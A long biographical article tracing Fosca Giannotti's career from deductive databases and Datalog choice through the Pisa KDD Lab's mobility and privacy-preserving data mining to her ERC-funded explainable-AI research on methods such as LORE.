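# Fosca Giannotti: a career from logic databases and data mining to explainable AI

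## Education in Pisa and early research on logic and databases, 1982 to the mid-1990s

Fosca Giannotti is an Italian computer scientist who has been a professor at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa since 2021. She became known for her work in data mining, the automatic search for regular patterns in large collections of data. Her laboratory's biography, Pisa KDD Lab's *Giannotti Fosca*, describes her as a pioneer in mining records of people's movements, in social network analysis and in data mining that protects privacy. According to Scuola Normale Superiore's *Fosca Giannotti*, she now researches explainable AI, methods that give people understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs.

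### The institutions in Pisa

Fosca Giannotti spent nearly all of her career in Pisa. The University of Pisa opened Italy's first degree course in computing in 1969. *Università di Pisa, 50 anni fa partiva il primo corso di laurea* (Tom's Hardware, 2019) traces the course to a project that had built the country's first scientific computer, the Calcolatrice Elettronica Pisana, in use from 1961. The same project led to a national computing centre, CNUCE. In 1973 CNUCE passed from the University to the CNR (Consiglio Nazionale delle Ricerche), Italy's National Research Council, a state body that runs its own research institutes. Maria Chiara Carrozza, a former president of the CNR, describes the transfer in a preface to Agosti and Cantoni's *Storia dell'informatica italiana* (2025), and credits CNUCE's researchers with connecting Italy to the internet on 30 April 1986. Giannotti joined CNUCE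 in 1990.

The CNR later merged CNUCE with a second Pisa institute to form ISTI, the Institute of Information Science and Technologies. ISTI-CNR dates the merger to July 2000 and full operation to 2002, but CNR's *Institute of information science and technologies "Alessandro Faedo" (ISTI)* gives 2002 as the founding date. Giannotti remained a CNR employee when she moved from CNUCE to ISTI in 2001, a date that fits only the earlier founding.

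The Scuola Normale is a small, selective public university, separate from the University of Pisa. It had no chair of computer science before hers.

### Degree and first posts

Giannotti enrolled in 1977. She told the online magazine Morning Future that women then made up 40 per cent of the students, but in an interview with the newspaper Corriere della Sera, *Io, prima informatica con cattedra alla Normale* (Permisi, 2021), she put the share at about half. She also told Permisi that she was the first graduate in her family and her village, Chiozza, in the Apennines.

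Giannotti graduated in 1982 with a laurea, the degree Italian universities awarded at the time. It was a single course of at least four years that ended in a thesis, with no lower degree before it and no separate master's after it. Italy split it into a three-year and a two-year degree only around 2000. In English, the Scuola Normale Superiore calls her degree a "B.Sc." and the Pisa KDD Lab calls it a "Master Degree". Neither is an exact equivalent, but a master's is closer. The lab's page gives her mark as "110/100 cum laude", evidently a slip for 110 out of 110, the top mark on the Italian scale, with honours.

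None of her institutional biographies mentions a doctorate. That is not very surprising, since according to Tom's Hardware, Italy's first doctoral programme in computer science, also at Pisa, began in 1983, the year after she graduated.

The University of Pisa's staff page, *Fosca Giannotti*, gives the fullest dated account of her early posts. She was a research fellow at the University from 1982 to 1984, worked at the Systems & Management R&D Lab in Pisa from 1987 to 1990, and then became a CNR researcher at CNUCE, where she stayed until 2001. The page lists no post between 1984 and 1987, but she was publishing in those years. The online bibliography dblp's *Fosca Giannotti* starts in 1985 with a paper on the type system of Galileo, a programming language for databases, and another on symbolic evaluation, running a program on symbols instead of actual inputs so that a tool can simplify it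 in advance. Dino Pedreschi, with whom she later led the KDD Lab, co-wrote both.

In a 1990 paper, Giannotti and C. Bertazzoni described RASP, a program that allocated resources to software projects. The paper probably reflects her years at Systems & Management. The University of Pisa's page also lists expert systems for resource allocation among her research topics.

Her first long stay abroad was in 1989–90 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an industrial research consortium in Austin, Texas, on a joint NATO and CNR fellowship. She visited CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam, in 1993 and the computer science department of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1995. The Scuola Normale's biography also lists the Sorbonne in Paris, without a date, but the other two biographies do not.

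Giannotti's biographies do not name the groups that hosted her in Austin and Los Angeles, but the dates and a co-author suggest that both stays were connected to a database system called LDL++. Researchers at MCC in Austin began the system in 1989 and finished it at UCLA in 2000, according to *The Deductive Database System LDL++* by Arni, Ong and colleagues. Carlo Zaniolo, one of its designers, was already writing papers with Giannotti in 1991.

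### Deductive databases

An ordinary database stores facts in tables and answers questions about what the tables contain. A deductive database also holds logical rules, from which the system derives facts that nobody entered. The standard language for such rules is Datalog. Here is a small Datalog program, in which the sign ":-" means "if" and capital letters stand for variables:

```
parent(ann, bob).
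parent(bob, carla).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), ancestor(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts and the last two are rules. The system applies the rules to the facts, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until a pass produces nothing new. On the first pass it derives that Ann is an ancestor of Bob and that Bob is an ancestor of Carla. On the second it derives that Ann is an ancestor of Carla, and then it stops. Logicians call this stopping point a fixpoint. A plain Datalog program always reaches the same one, whatever order the system works in.

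That uniqueness is a large part of Datalog's appeal, and it is also a restriction. A plain Datalog program derives everything that follows from the facts, so a programmer has no way to ask for any one of several acceptable answers. Arni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university that assigns advisers, here slightly simplified:

```
student(jim, engineering).
professor(ohm, engineering).
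professor(bell, engineering).
adviser(S, P) :- student(S, M), professor(P, M).
```

The rule makes professor P an adviser of student S whenever both belong to the same subject M. It gives Jim two advisers, Ohm and Bell. If the university allows only one per student, the programmer has to add a further condition to the rule:

```
adviser(S, P) :- student(S, M), professor(P, M),
                 choice((S), (P)).
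```

The condition choice((S), (P)) imposes a functional dependency, meaning that each value of S may go with only one value of P. The program now has two correct results, one in which Ohm advises Jim and one in which Bell does, and it is "non-deterministic" because the system may return either. With a second engineering student, there would be four correct results, and in two of them one professor would advise both students. A programmer can rule that out by also writing choice((P), (S)), which leaves only the two one-to-one assignments.

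### What Giannotti and her co-authors added

Ravi Krishnamurthy and Shamim Naqvi proposed the choice construct. Giannotti, Pedreschi, Domenico Saccà and Zaniolo later contributed a revised version, which they called dynamic choice, in *Non-Determinism in Deductive Databases*, published in the proceedings of a Munich conference in December 1991. In *Greedy Algorithms in Datalog*, Sergio Greco and Zaniolo credit the revision to both this paper and a 1990 paper by Saccà and Zaniolo.

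The original construct was too weak in recursive rules, where a relation appears in its own definition. Finding a spanning tree, a set of links that connects every point of a network without loops, needs such a rule:

```
tree(root, a).
tree(X, Y) :- tree(W, X), edge(X, Y), Y ≠ a,
              choice((Y), (X)).
```

Starting from point a, the rule extends the tree along any available edge, and the choice condition allows each new point Y only one predecessor X. If three points a, b and c are all linked to each other, the system can attach both b and c to a, attach b to a and then c to b, or attach c to a and then b to c. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, because a point that already has a predecessor cannot get another. Dynamic choice can express this query, while Arni and colleagues note that neither plain Datalog nor the earlier version of choice can.

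A program with several correct results also needs a precise definition of "correct". Giannotti and her co-authors supplied one by translating each choice into ordinary rules with negation. For the advisers, with the names changed for readability, the translation is:

```
adviser(S, P)  :- student(S, M), professor(P, M),
                  chosen(S, P).
chosen(S, P)   :- student(S, M), professor(P, M),
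                  not rejected(S, P).
rejected(S, P) :- chosen(S, Q), P ≠ Q.
```

A professor is chosen unless rejected, and rejected if the student already has somebody else. This is circular, so applying the rules until nothing new appears does not settle it. The paper instead uses stable models. To find one, assume a set of conclusions, apply the rules, and accept the set only if the rules return exactly the same set. Suppose Ohm is chosen for Jim. Then the third rule rejects Bell, nothing rejects Ohm, and the second rule chooses Ohm, as assumed. The same works for Bell. If we assume neither is chosen, nothing rejects either of them and the rules choose both, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming both are chosen also fails, because choosing each one causes the other to be rejected. That leaves two stable models, one for each acceptable assignment.

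Circular rules with negation may have no stable model ("p if not p" has none). Arni and colleagues credit the 1991 paper with the theorem that a choice program always has at least one stable model if its original rules contain no negation. Every stable model of such a program satisfies the one-adviser limit.

Finding stable models is in general NP-hard, which means roughly that every known method can take time exponential in the size of the problem. For choice programs without negation, however, the running time grows only polynomially with the amount of data. The system keeps a table of its choices and discards any new result that conflicts with one of them. It never has to backtrack, because an early choice can always be extended to a complete answer, even if someone adds more facts to the database.

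### How much choice can express

Choice also helps, less obviously, with questions that have only one right answer, such as whether a table has an odd number of entries. Datalog cannot answer this, even with the usual restricted form of negation, because its rules treat all entries alike and cannot take them one at a time. That would require an order, with a first entry and a next one. A database could supply one, such as the order in which it stores the entries, but answers might then depend on that arbitrary order.

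A program that uses choice can create an order as it runs. Two choice conditions link the entries into a chain, giving each entry at most one successor and one predecessor. Further rules label the entries alternately odd and even along the chain and check the last entry's label. The order is arbitrary, but every order gives the same answer. For example, three entries can form six different chains, and all six give the answer "odd".

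This trick applies much more generally. Giannotti and Pedreschi (1998), in *Datalog with Nondeterministic Choice Computes NDB-PTIME*, showed that Datalog with choice can compute every query in NDB-PTIME, the class of non-deterministic database queries that a computer can answer in polynomial time. They had published a first version with Luca Corciulo in 1993. *Semantic and expressive power of non-deterministic constructs of deductive databases* (Giannotti and Pedreschi, 1996), a longer report, ranks the various choice operators by expressive power. A journal version followed in 2001, with Zaniolo as the third author.

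The LDL++ paper is limited evidence of this work's importance, since Zaniolo co-wrote both. Better evidence comes from Hu, Karp and colleagues, who had no such connection. Their 2021 paper, *The Choice Construct in the Soufflé Language*, added choice to Soufflé, a Datalog system that programmers use to find bugs and security holes in software. They cite Giannotti and her co-authors for the formal meaning of choice inside a rule. Their spanning-tree program needed one rule with choice and 21 without it, and choice made some algorithms of this type up to 10,000 times faster.

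Hu and colleagues changed the 1990s design, in which the choice condition applies only to the rule that contains it. The spanning-tree program above needs the extra condition Y ≠ a because a separate line adds the starting point, and the choice condition does not cover that line. Without Y ≠ a, the second rule could add a link back to the start. Hu and colleagues consider this manageable in a 1990s database program with a handful of rules, but error-prone in a modern one with hundreds. They attach the restriction to the whole table instead, and show that the two designs can express the same things. The Soufflé documentation still teaches the construct using the example of students and advisers.

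### Other work, and what carried over

Giannotti also worked on program analysis, and dblp lists at least as many of her papers from 1990 to 1995 on this subject as on choice. Much of this work used abstract interpretation, a technique for working out properties of a program from approximate values without running it on real data. She applied the technique to database transactions with Giuseppe Amato and Gianni Mainetto, and she and Diego Latella applied it to LOTOS, a language for specifying systems whose parts run at the same time.

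The logic work led fairly directly into data mining, which became her main field after the founding of the KDD Lab in the mid-1990s. A chain that visits the entries of a table one by one can also count them, and Arni and colleagues use it to define counts and other aggregates inside the logic language. A program needs such aggregates to find, for example, which products customers tend to buy together. The titles in her bibliography reflect this shift. A 1999 paper combines deduction and induction to mine supermarket sales data, a 2002 paper presents a system called LDL-Mine, and a 2004 chapter is titled *Towards a Logic Query Language for Data Mining*.

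The link to her later work on explaining AI decisions is looser. A 2024 paper of hers uses if-then rules to explain the outputs of opaque models, and two of her co-authors on it, Pedreschi and Franco Turini, had already written with her on symbolic evaluation in 1985. Her biographies do not connect the rules in these explanations to the rules of logic databases, and if-then rules are common enough in machine learning that she could have come to them another way.

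## The KDD Lab and the mining of social and mobility data, mid-1990s to 2017

Giannotti moved into data mining as co-head of a new group, the KDD Lab. She and Dino Pedreschi set it up as a joint group of their workplaces, hers being CNUCE and his the University of Pisa's computer science department. KDD stands for "knowledge discovery in databases", the whole process of preparing data, searching it for patterns and interpreting the results.

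### The founding of the lab

The lab's starting date is uncertain. Pisa KDD Lab gives 1994. A biography from Falling Walls, a Berlin science organisation, gives the same year but in nearly the same words, so it is hardly independent evidence. The Scuola Normale says Giannotti has co-led the lab since 1996. The dates could both be right if the joint leadership began two years after the lab did. Her publications do not settle the matter, since dblp lists no paper of hers with data mining in its title before 1999.

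The lab was public by 21 July 1999, when Pedreschi (1999) announced its website in *new web site*, a notice to readers of the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets. The group planned to turn the patterns it found into "business rules" that end users could readily apply. It also planned a software environment built on a logic database language, so that an analyst could mine data and query the results in one place. The second plan continued Giannotti's earlier work on Datalog.

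Giannotti's CV at the University of Pisa describes the lab as the first Italian research group devoted to data mining and one of the first in Europe. The lab's pages describe it only as one of the earliest.

### Pedreschi and the other members

Pedreschi is a professor of computer science at the University of Pisa, and his career closely parallels Giannotti's. Pisa KDD Lab's *Pedreschi Dino* lists a doctorate from Pisa in 1987 and research stays in Austin, Amsterdam and Los Angeles in the same years as hers, although in Austin he was at the University of Texas and she was at MCC. He also helped found Pisa's master's degree in Business Informatics, where she taught data mining.

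The author list of a 2001 paper on web caching (keeping copies of pages that users are likely to request again) gives a fair picture of the early group: Francesco Bonchi, Giannotti, Cristian Gozzi, Giuseppe Manco, Mirco Nanni, Pedreschi, Chiara Renso and Salvatore Ruggieri. In 1999, Franco Turini, who had written with Giannotti since 1985, described the planned software environment with her, Manco and Pedreschi.

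Nanni first published with Giannotti in 1997, on logic databases, and later worked with her on movement data. Ruggieri worked on web caching before moving to the lab's research on black-box models. Anna Monreale arrived later. Her first papers with Giannotti, from 2008, were about predicting where a person will go next, and she then regularly co-authored papers on privacy.

ISTI-CNR's *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (KDD)* names Nanni as the current head of the lab's unit at ISTI and lists Giannotti and Ruggieri as research associates. The lab's page on Giannotti still describes her as its leader.

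### Tax audits and shopping baskets

One of the lab's first applications was tax fraud. In 1999 Bonchi, Giannotti, Gianni Mainetto and Pedreschi published *A Classification-Based Methodology for Planning Audit Strategies in Fraud Detection*. Classification means learning from past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones. In audit planning, the past cases are taxpayers whom the tax office has already audited, and the outcome is the unpaid tax it found.

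The number of correct predictions is a poor measure of success here, because audits cost money. If an audit costs €2,000, a program that finds ninety people who each owe €1,000 loses money, while one that finds ten who each owe €50,000 is very useful. The past cases are also a problem because they include only people whom the office chose to audit, so a program can repeat the office's old habits. Giannotti returned to tax fraud in 2009 with a method called SNIPER.

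Another early subject was the search for products that customers often buy together. A set of products has a support, which is the number of shopping baskets that contain the whole set. The analyst chooses a minimum, the support threshold, and the program looks for every set that reaches it. With thousands of products there are far too many sets to check them all, but a set can never have more support than a smaller set inside it. If too few baskets contain both bread and candles, the program can ignore every larger set that includes both.

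ExAnte, which Giannotti introduced in 2003 with Bonchi, Alessio Mazzanti and Pedreschi, shrinks the data before this search begins. If an analyst wants only sets of products worth at least €50 in total, the program can delete a basket worth €40, because it cannot contain such a set. Some products may then appear in too few baskets to reach the threshold, so the program can delete them too. This lowers the value of other baskets, some of which may fall below €50. The program repeats the two steps until nothing more can be deleted.

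### Trajectory patterns

In 2006 Giannotti, Nanni and Pedreschi added the typical times between events to frequent sequences of events. Their example was a visitor to a website who opens a second page after 2 seconds and a third one 90 seconds later. They then applied the idea to movement in *T-patterns*, a technical report from the same year, which described a way to find the sequences of places that many people visit with similar travel times. The published version, *Trajectory Pattern Mining*, appeared at the KDD conference in 2007 with Fabio Pinelli as a fourth author.

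A trajectory is a list of positions with the time of each, for example from a GPS receiver or a mobile phone network. A trajectory pattern is a sequence of places with a travel time for each leg. A trajectory contains the pattern if it visits the places in that order and its travel time α′ for each leg differs from the pattern's time α by at most τ, a tolerance that the analyst chooses. The pattern's support is the number of trajectories that contain it.

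Here is an invented example with four cars:

| Car | Starts in suburb | Reaches school | Reaches hospital | Travel times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7:30 | 7:50 | 8:01 | 20 and 11 minutes |
| 2 | 7:45 | 8:07 | 8:16 | 22 and 9 minutes |
| 3 | 8:10 | 8:28 | 8:40 | 18 and 12 minutes |
| 4 | 7:40 | 8:00 | 8:35 | 20 and 35 minutes |

One example is the pattern "suburb, 20 minutes, school, 10 minutes, hospital", with a tolerance of 3 minutes and a support threshold of three cars. Cars 1, 2 and 3 contain the pattern. Car 4 does not, because its second leg took 35 minutes. The support is therefore three, so the pattern is frequent. With a threshold of four, only the first leg, from suburb to school, would be frequent. Neither the time of day nor the route between two places matters.

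Any first leg of 19 to 21 minutes, combined with any second leg of 9 to 12 minutes, also fits the same three cars. These combinations give infinitely many frequent patterns, so the program reports ranges of times.

In the example, the analyst already knows which places matter. When the analyst doesn't know them, the program can find them by laying a grid over the map and counting how many trajectories pass through or near each cell. It starts with the busiest cell and extends it into a rectangle, one row or column at a time, always in the direction that keeps the average count highest. It stops when every extension would bring the average below the threshold, add no busy cell or overlap an earlier rectangle. Then it moves to the busiest cell that is still free.

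Giannotti and her colleagues tried two versions of this. The static version finds the regions once, at the start, while the dynamic version finds new regions after every step. After finding a busy first region, the dynamic version keeps only the trajectories that pass through that region, cuts off the part of each one before that point, and looks for busy regions in what is left. It can drop the other trajectories because a longer pattern never has more support than its beginning.

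Both versions are approximations because an exact search, which would have to treat places and times together, becomes unmanageable even for short patterns. A pattern of n places has two coordinates for each place and n − 1 travel times, which makes 3n − 1 numbers, so a pattern of three places has eight.

The report's real data consisted of 112,203 positions recorded from 273 trucks in Athens. Both versions found several frequent patterns. In the one the report describes, trucks drove from one region to a second and ended in a third next to the first, making nearly a round trip. The dynamic version found two main timings for this pattern. In one, the first leg took 330 to 445 time units and the second took 116 to 190. In the other, the first leg took 400 to 513 and the second took 41 to 61. The static version merged the second and third regions, which gave a coarser picture of the same trips.

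The test showed that the method could run on real data and produce a pattern that a person can interpret, but nobody checked whether the result would help a traffic planner. Giannotti and colleagues called the experiments preliminary. On artificial data, the running time of both versions grew almost in proportion to the number of trajectories. The static version was faster at very high and very low support thresholds, but at some thresholds in between it exceeded the 60-minute limit.

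By 2011 the group was doing much larger studies, analysing the trips of tens of thousands of private cars tracked by GPS for weeks. It had also built M-Atlas, a system with its own query language for movement data. WhereNext, a program that Giannotti presented in 2009 with Monreale, Pinelli and Roberto Trasarti, uses trajectory patterns to predict a person's next location. In the example above, it might predict that a car that has just taken 20 minutes from the suburb to the school will reach the hospital in about 10 more minutes. The lab also studied its own region, and in 2014 it found from GPS data that Pisa attracted more car traffic than anywhere else in Tuscany except Florence and Prato, according to ISTI-CNR.

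### Posts at ISTI and work on social networks

Giannotti became a senior researcher when she moved to ISTI in 2001 and a director of research there in 2007. From 2006 to 2009 she was national coordinator for data mining and the semantic web (web data that machines can interpret) in the CNR's computing department. She returned to UCLA as a visiting researcher in 2006.

In September 2004 Giannotti co-chaired ECML/PKDD, the joint European conference on machine learning and knowledge discovery, in Pisa with Pedreschi, Jean-François Boulicaut and Floriana Esposito. In 2008 she was program chair of ICDM, an international data mining conference run by the engineering association IEEE. She later chaired the ECML/PKDD steering committee.

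In 2009–10 Giannotti and Pedreschi visited the laboratory of Albert-László Barabási, a physicist who studies networks, at Northeastern University in Boston. They published *Human Mobility, Social Ties, and Link Prediction* with Barabási, Dashun Wang and Chaoming Song in 2011. Link prediction means guessing which members of a network will connect. Records of movement can help because people who are often in the same place at the same time are more likely to know each other.

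Networks became a large part of her work after the visit, although she had already published on them in 2009. With Michele Coscia, Giulio Rossetti and Pedreschi, she developed DEMON (2012), a method for finding communities in a network. It starts from the connections around each member and builds up to the whole network. It allows communities to overlap, which is realistic because most people belong to a family, a workplace and several groups of friends at once. Other papers used mobile phone records to estimate the well-being of a population.

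### Privacy and fairness

Movement data are hard to anonymize because a car's record still shows where the car spends every night, even after the owner's name is deleted. Giannotti worked on this problem while developing the trajectory methods. According to an earlier biography from the Pisa KDD Lab, she coordinated GeoPKDD, a European project on "Geographic Privacy-aware Knowledge Discovery and Delivery". She also led a working group on privacy and security in KDUBIQ, a European research network.

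Published patterns can identify people even when the individual records are kept secret. Suppose a hospital reports that 80 of its patients are diabetic and over 60, and that 79 are diabetic, over 60 and married. Both groups are large, but subtraction shows that exactly one patient is diabetic, over 60 and unmarried, and a neighbour may know who that is. Giannotti worked on such leaks with Maurizio Atzori, Bonchi and Pedreschi from 2005 to 2008. Their *k-Anonymous Patterns* (2005) applies k-anonymity, a standard from data publishing, to patterns. Under this standard, any group that a reader can single out must have at least k members. With k set to 10, the hospital could not publish both numbers unaltered.

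Sometimes a data owner wants to share records but conceal a particular pattern. Giannotti studied this case with Osman Abul and Bonchi in *Hiding Sequential and Spatiotemporal Patterns* (2010). In the example of the four cars, the owner could delete car 1's stop at the hospital. The support of the timed pattern would fall from three to two, so a search with a threshold of three would miss it. But car 1's record would then be false, and a search with a lower threshold would still find the pattern.

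*Movement Data Anonymity through Generalization* (2010), which Giannotti wrote with Monreale and five others, instead replaces exact positions with larger areas. Larger areas protect people better but make the data less useful. Such trade-offs are easier to manage if analysts plan for them from the start. This approach is known as privacy by design, and Giannotti, Monreale and their co-authors applied it to large-scale data analysis in a 2014 paper.

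In May 2014 the lab also started TagMyDay, which asked residents of the Pisa area to volunteer to record their movements with a phone app. The participants had consented to share their data, but they may not travel the way other residents do.

Protecting privacy does not prevent discrimination. A bank that mines its old loan decisions might find the rule "if the applicant is a woman from district X, refuse". The rule may summarise thousands of cases and identify nobody, but following it would be unfair to those women. From 2012 to 2015 Giannotti worked on both problems with Sara Hajian, Josep Domingo-Ferrer, Monreale and Pedreschi. Their papers include *Fair Pattern Discovery* (2014) and *Discrimination- and Privacy-Aware Patterns* (2015). A person can read a rule like the bank's and object to it, which is much harder with the black-box models that the group studied next.

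### SoBigData

Giannotti coordinated SoBigData, a European research infrastructure that provides shared data, software and expertise for analysing social data. The lab held a first workshop to plan it in July 2013. That October, she joined the group that advised the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme on research infrastructures.

The European Union then funded SoBigData as a project. *SoBigData Research Infrastructure*, its entry in the EU's CORDIS database of research results, lists among the project's products an archive platform and a set of integrated methods and services for "social mining", the lab's term for data mining applied to social life. Giannotti told Morning Future that the aim was to make big-data techniques available to other fields of research, in the spirit of open science. An economist or sociologist could then use them without building a data-mining laboratory.

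Giannotti said in that interview that SoBigData included "a dozen" research centres, while her biographies list ten. The number may have changed over time. The Falling Walls biography, from her years at the CNR, lists her as the current coordinator, and the lab's page, updated after she moved to the Scuola Normale in 2021, lists her as the former coordinator.

SoBigData continued after its first grant ended. In 2021 the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures, which advises on the facilities Europe should develop, added SoBigData to its roadmap. As of 2026, ISTI-CNR lists SoBigData.it, a project to strengthen the Italian part of the infrastructure, among the KDD Lab's projects.

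## Explaining black-box decisions: the research and the European grant, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 Giannotti's group was studying black boxes, decision systems whose outputs people can see without knowing the reasons for them. Her proposal for a large European grant, quoted in CORDIS's *Justifying AI decision making*, begins with a story about a wealthy friend who asked his bank for a credit card for a holiday. The bank offered him very little credit, and the teller could not explain why. He asked the bank's executives and learned that an algorithm had lowered his credit score. After a long investigation, the reason turned out to be the bad credit of his house's former owner.

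The mistake was simple, but the system output only a low score, which gave the staff no hint of where to look. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues collected similar cases in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), including an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. They also pointed to the GDPR, the European data protection law that took effect in May 2018. The law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that seriously affect them, although lawyers were already arguing over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

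### The 2018 survey

In August 2018 Giannotti, Riccardo Guidotti, Monreale, Ruggieri, Turini and Pedreschi published *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* in *ACM Computing Surveys*. The survey has more than 7,000 citations, according to the grant's last report on CORDIS, *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*. The group used this survey and later ones to sort the field into two approaches.

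A post-hoc method leaves the black box unchanged and adds an explanation afterwards. For example, a bank might keep its neural network and train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. A model that is interpretable by design, such as a short list of if-then rules, needs no added explanation because people can read the reasons directly from the model.

A global surrogate imitates the black box for all customers, so it tends to be too large to read or too crude. A local surrogate imitates it only for customers similar to the one asking for an explanation.

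### How LORE works

In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), Guidotti, Pedreschi, Giannotti and three colleagues presented LORE, a method for explaining individual decisions. They assumed that the boundary between "grant" and "deny" may be very complicated across all customers but is usually simple near any one of them. Using LORE doesn't require access to the black box's internals or training data, but it does require knowing which features the black box uses and being able to query it without limit.

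Suppose a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 applies for a loan, and the black box's output is "deny". LORE first invents about 1,000 similar applicants with a genetic algorithm, a search method that makes random changes to a set of candidates, keeps the best ones and repeats. It runs the search twice, once for applicants who get the same decision and once for applicants who get the opposite one. Each search has its own fitness function, the score that determines which candidates survive:

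```
same decision:      I[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]
opposite decision:  I[b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]
```

Here x is the real applicant, z is an invented one, and b is the black box's decision. I[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The distance d runs from 0 for identical applicants to 1 for completely different ones. With invented distances, four candidates would score as follows:

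| Candidate | Distance | Decision | Same-decision score | Opposite-decision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the applicant | 0 | deny | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Income 780 | 0.01 | deny | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| Income 950 | 0.05 | grant | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Age 50, income 3,000 | 0.60 | grant | 0.40 | 1.40 |

The last term in each formula penalises exact copies, which would otherwise score highest in the same-decision search. In the opposite-decision search, the clerk with an income of 950 scores higher than the 50-year-old because the black box accepts both but the clerk is closer to the real applicant. The two searches therefore produce examples on both sides of the nearby decision boundary.

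Both searches start with only copies of the applicant. In each of ten generations, LORE keeps the fittest candidates, swaps some values between pairs of them, and replaces other values with random ones that are realistic for the data. It queries the black box to score each new candidate, so one explanation can take around 10,000 queries.

LORE then trains a decision tree on the invented applicants and the black box's decisions about them. A decision tree is a series of questions that leads to an outcome. In an example from the paper, the clerk's answers follow the path "age 25 or under, clerk, income 900 or less" to "deny". LORE gives this path as the rule that explains the decision.

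To find counterfactuals, statements of what would have to change for a different decision, LORE looks at every path that ends in "grant" and counts the conditions that the applicant fails:

| Path to "grant" | Failed conditions |
|---|---|
| Age 25 or under, clerk, income over 900 | 1 (income) |
| Age over 17 and up to 25, other job | 1 (job) |
| Age over 25, other job, income 1,500 or less | 2 (age, job) |
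| Age over 25, income over 1,500 | 2 (age, income) |

It keeps the paths with the fewest failures. The explanation is therefore that the applicant would get the loan with an income just over 900, or with a job other than clerk. (The paper prints "deny" as the outcome of these two counterfactuals, an evident slip for "grant".)

Counting conditions is a crude measure of how hard a change is, since earning slightly more and changing occupation both count as one. Some changes are impossible. In an example about criminal defendants, the rule for "high risk" includes being African-American, and one counterfactual is to be Native American. Defendants cannot change their race, but a defence lawyer would want to know that the rule includes it.

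### LORE's results in 2018

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three public datasets. One groups 48,842 people by income, one contains over 10,000 American defendants with risk scores from a program called COMPAS, and one lists 1,000 German borrowers as good or bad risks. They trained three types of black box on each dataset: a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees), a neural network and a support vector machine.

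The main rival was LIME, which generates random cases around the one in question and gives each feature a weight. The table shows how often each method's surrogate gave the same decision as the black box on the case it was explaining:

| Data and black box | LORE | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| German borrowers, random forest | 0.925 | 0.880 |
| German borrowers, neural network | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| German borrowers, support vector machine | 1.000 | 0.966 |
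| Defendants, random forest | 0.941 | 0.826 |
| Defendants, neural network | 0.987 | 0.902 |
| Defendants, support vector machine | 0.997 | 0.900 |
| Income, random forest | 0.901 | 0.824 |
| Income, neural network | 0.918 | 0.998 |
| Income, support vector machine | 0.985 | 0.987 |

LORE did better in six of the nine comparisons. Guidotti and colleagues also report that its decision trees matched the black box almost perfectly on the invented neighbours, with an average score of 0.993. But they measured this on the cases they had used to train the trees, so a high score is unsurprising.

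The counterfactuals were much less reliable. When the researchers changed a case to match LORE's counterfactual and queried the black box again, its decision matched the tree's prediction only 59 per cent of the time on average, so an applicant who made those changes could quite easily be turned down again. The four simpler ways of generating neighbours that the researchers tried did worse, scoring between 35 and 50 per cent.

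A second rival, Anchor, produces rules but no counterfactuals. Because both methods involve chance, the researchers ran each one ten times on the same case and scored how similar the features in the resulting rules were, with 1 meaning identical every time. For a support vector machine's decisions about German borrowers, LORE scored 0.82 and Anchor 0.32. LORE was more stable in every comparison, although its rules still varied between runs.

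The paper argues that people will find LORE's rules easier to follow than LIME's weights, but nobody had yet tested this on people. In 2024 the same six authors and Francesca Naretto published a follow-up journal article, *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*.

### The European grant

In the 2018 call, Giannotti applied for a European Research Council (ERC) Advanced Grant, which funds established researchers, and she won it in 2019. KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti* gives the amount as €2.5 million over five years. The project, number 834756, is called XAI, short for "explainable AI".

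The CNR, then Giannotti's employer, was the grant's original host. *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, a copy of EU data on the private website Opendata, web and dolomites, lists €1,265,750 for the CNR, €1,022,000 for the University of Pisa and €212,250 for the Scuola Normale. The host seems to have changed after Giannotti moved to the Scuola Normale in 2021. CORDIS now gives the host's address as 56126 Pisa, whereas the CNR's was in Rome. It gives the same postcode for a later grant of hers that the Scuola Normale hosts, and the University of Pisa lists itself only as a beneficiary of the earlier grant.

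The project began in autumn 2019 and was due to end in September 2024. It evidently received an extra year, since its last reporting period ran until 30 September 2025 and ISTI-CNR's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making* gives the project's length as 72 months.

The plan was to build global explanations from local ones, by explaining many individual decisions and then merging the explanations into a short description of the whole black box. Pedreschi and colleagues had illustrated such a merger in 2018 with two rules for refusing credit. One applies if a customer's credit balance is at most 200 and the checking balance at most 300, and the other swaps the two limits. The merged rule refuses credit if the credit balance is at most a and the checking balance at most 500 − a, for some a between 200 and 300. The merged rule is shorter, but it also covers a customer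 with 250 in each account, whom neither original rule covers. A merging method therefore has to balance simplicity against faithfulness to the black box. GLocalX, which Giannotti published in 2021 with Mattia Setzu, Guidotti, Monreale, Turini and Pedreschi, is the project's main method of this kind.

Other methods extended LORE to images and time series. Doctor XAI (2020) explains predictions made from a patient's past diagnoses. It uses an ontology, a structured map of how medical conditions relate, to invent plausible similar patients. Giannotti's grant supported the work, but CORDIS lists only Cecilia Panigutti, Alan Perotti and Pedreschi as authors. Giannotti also returned to privacy, studying with Naretto and Monreale whether a global explanation can leak information about the people in the training data.

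According to CORDIS, the project produced about 150 publications, 72 of them open access, and 14 doctoral theses. The project team supplied this account, and the claim in it that LORE outperforms its competitors goes further than the 2018 results.

### A test with health workers

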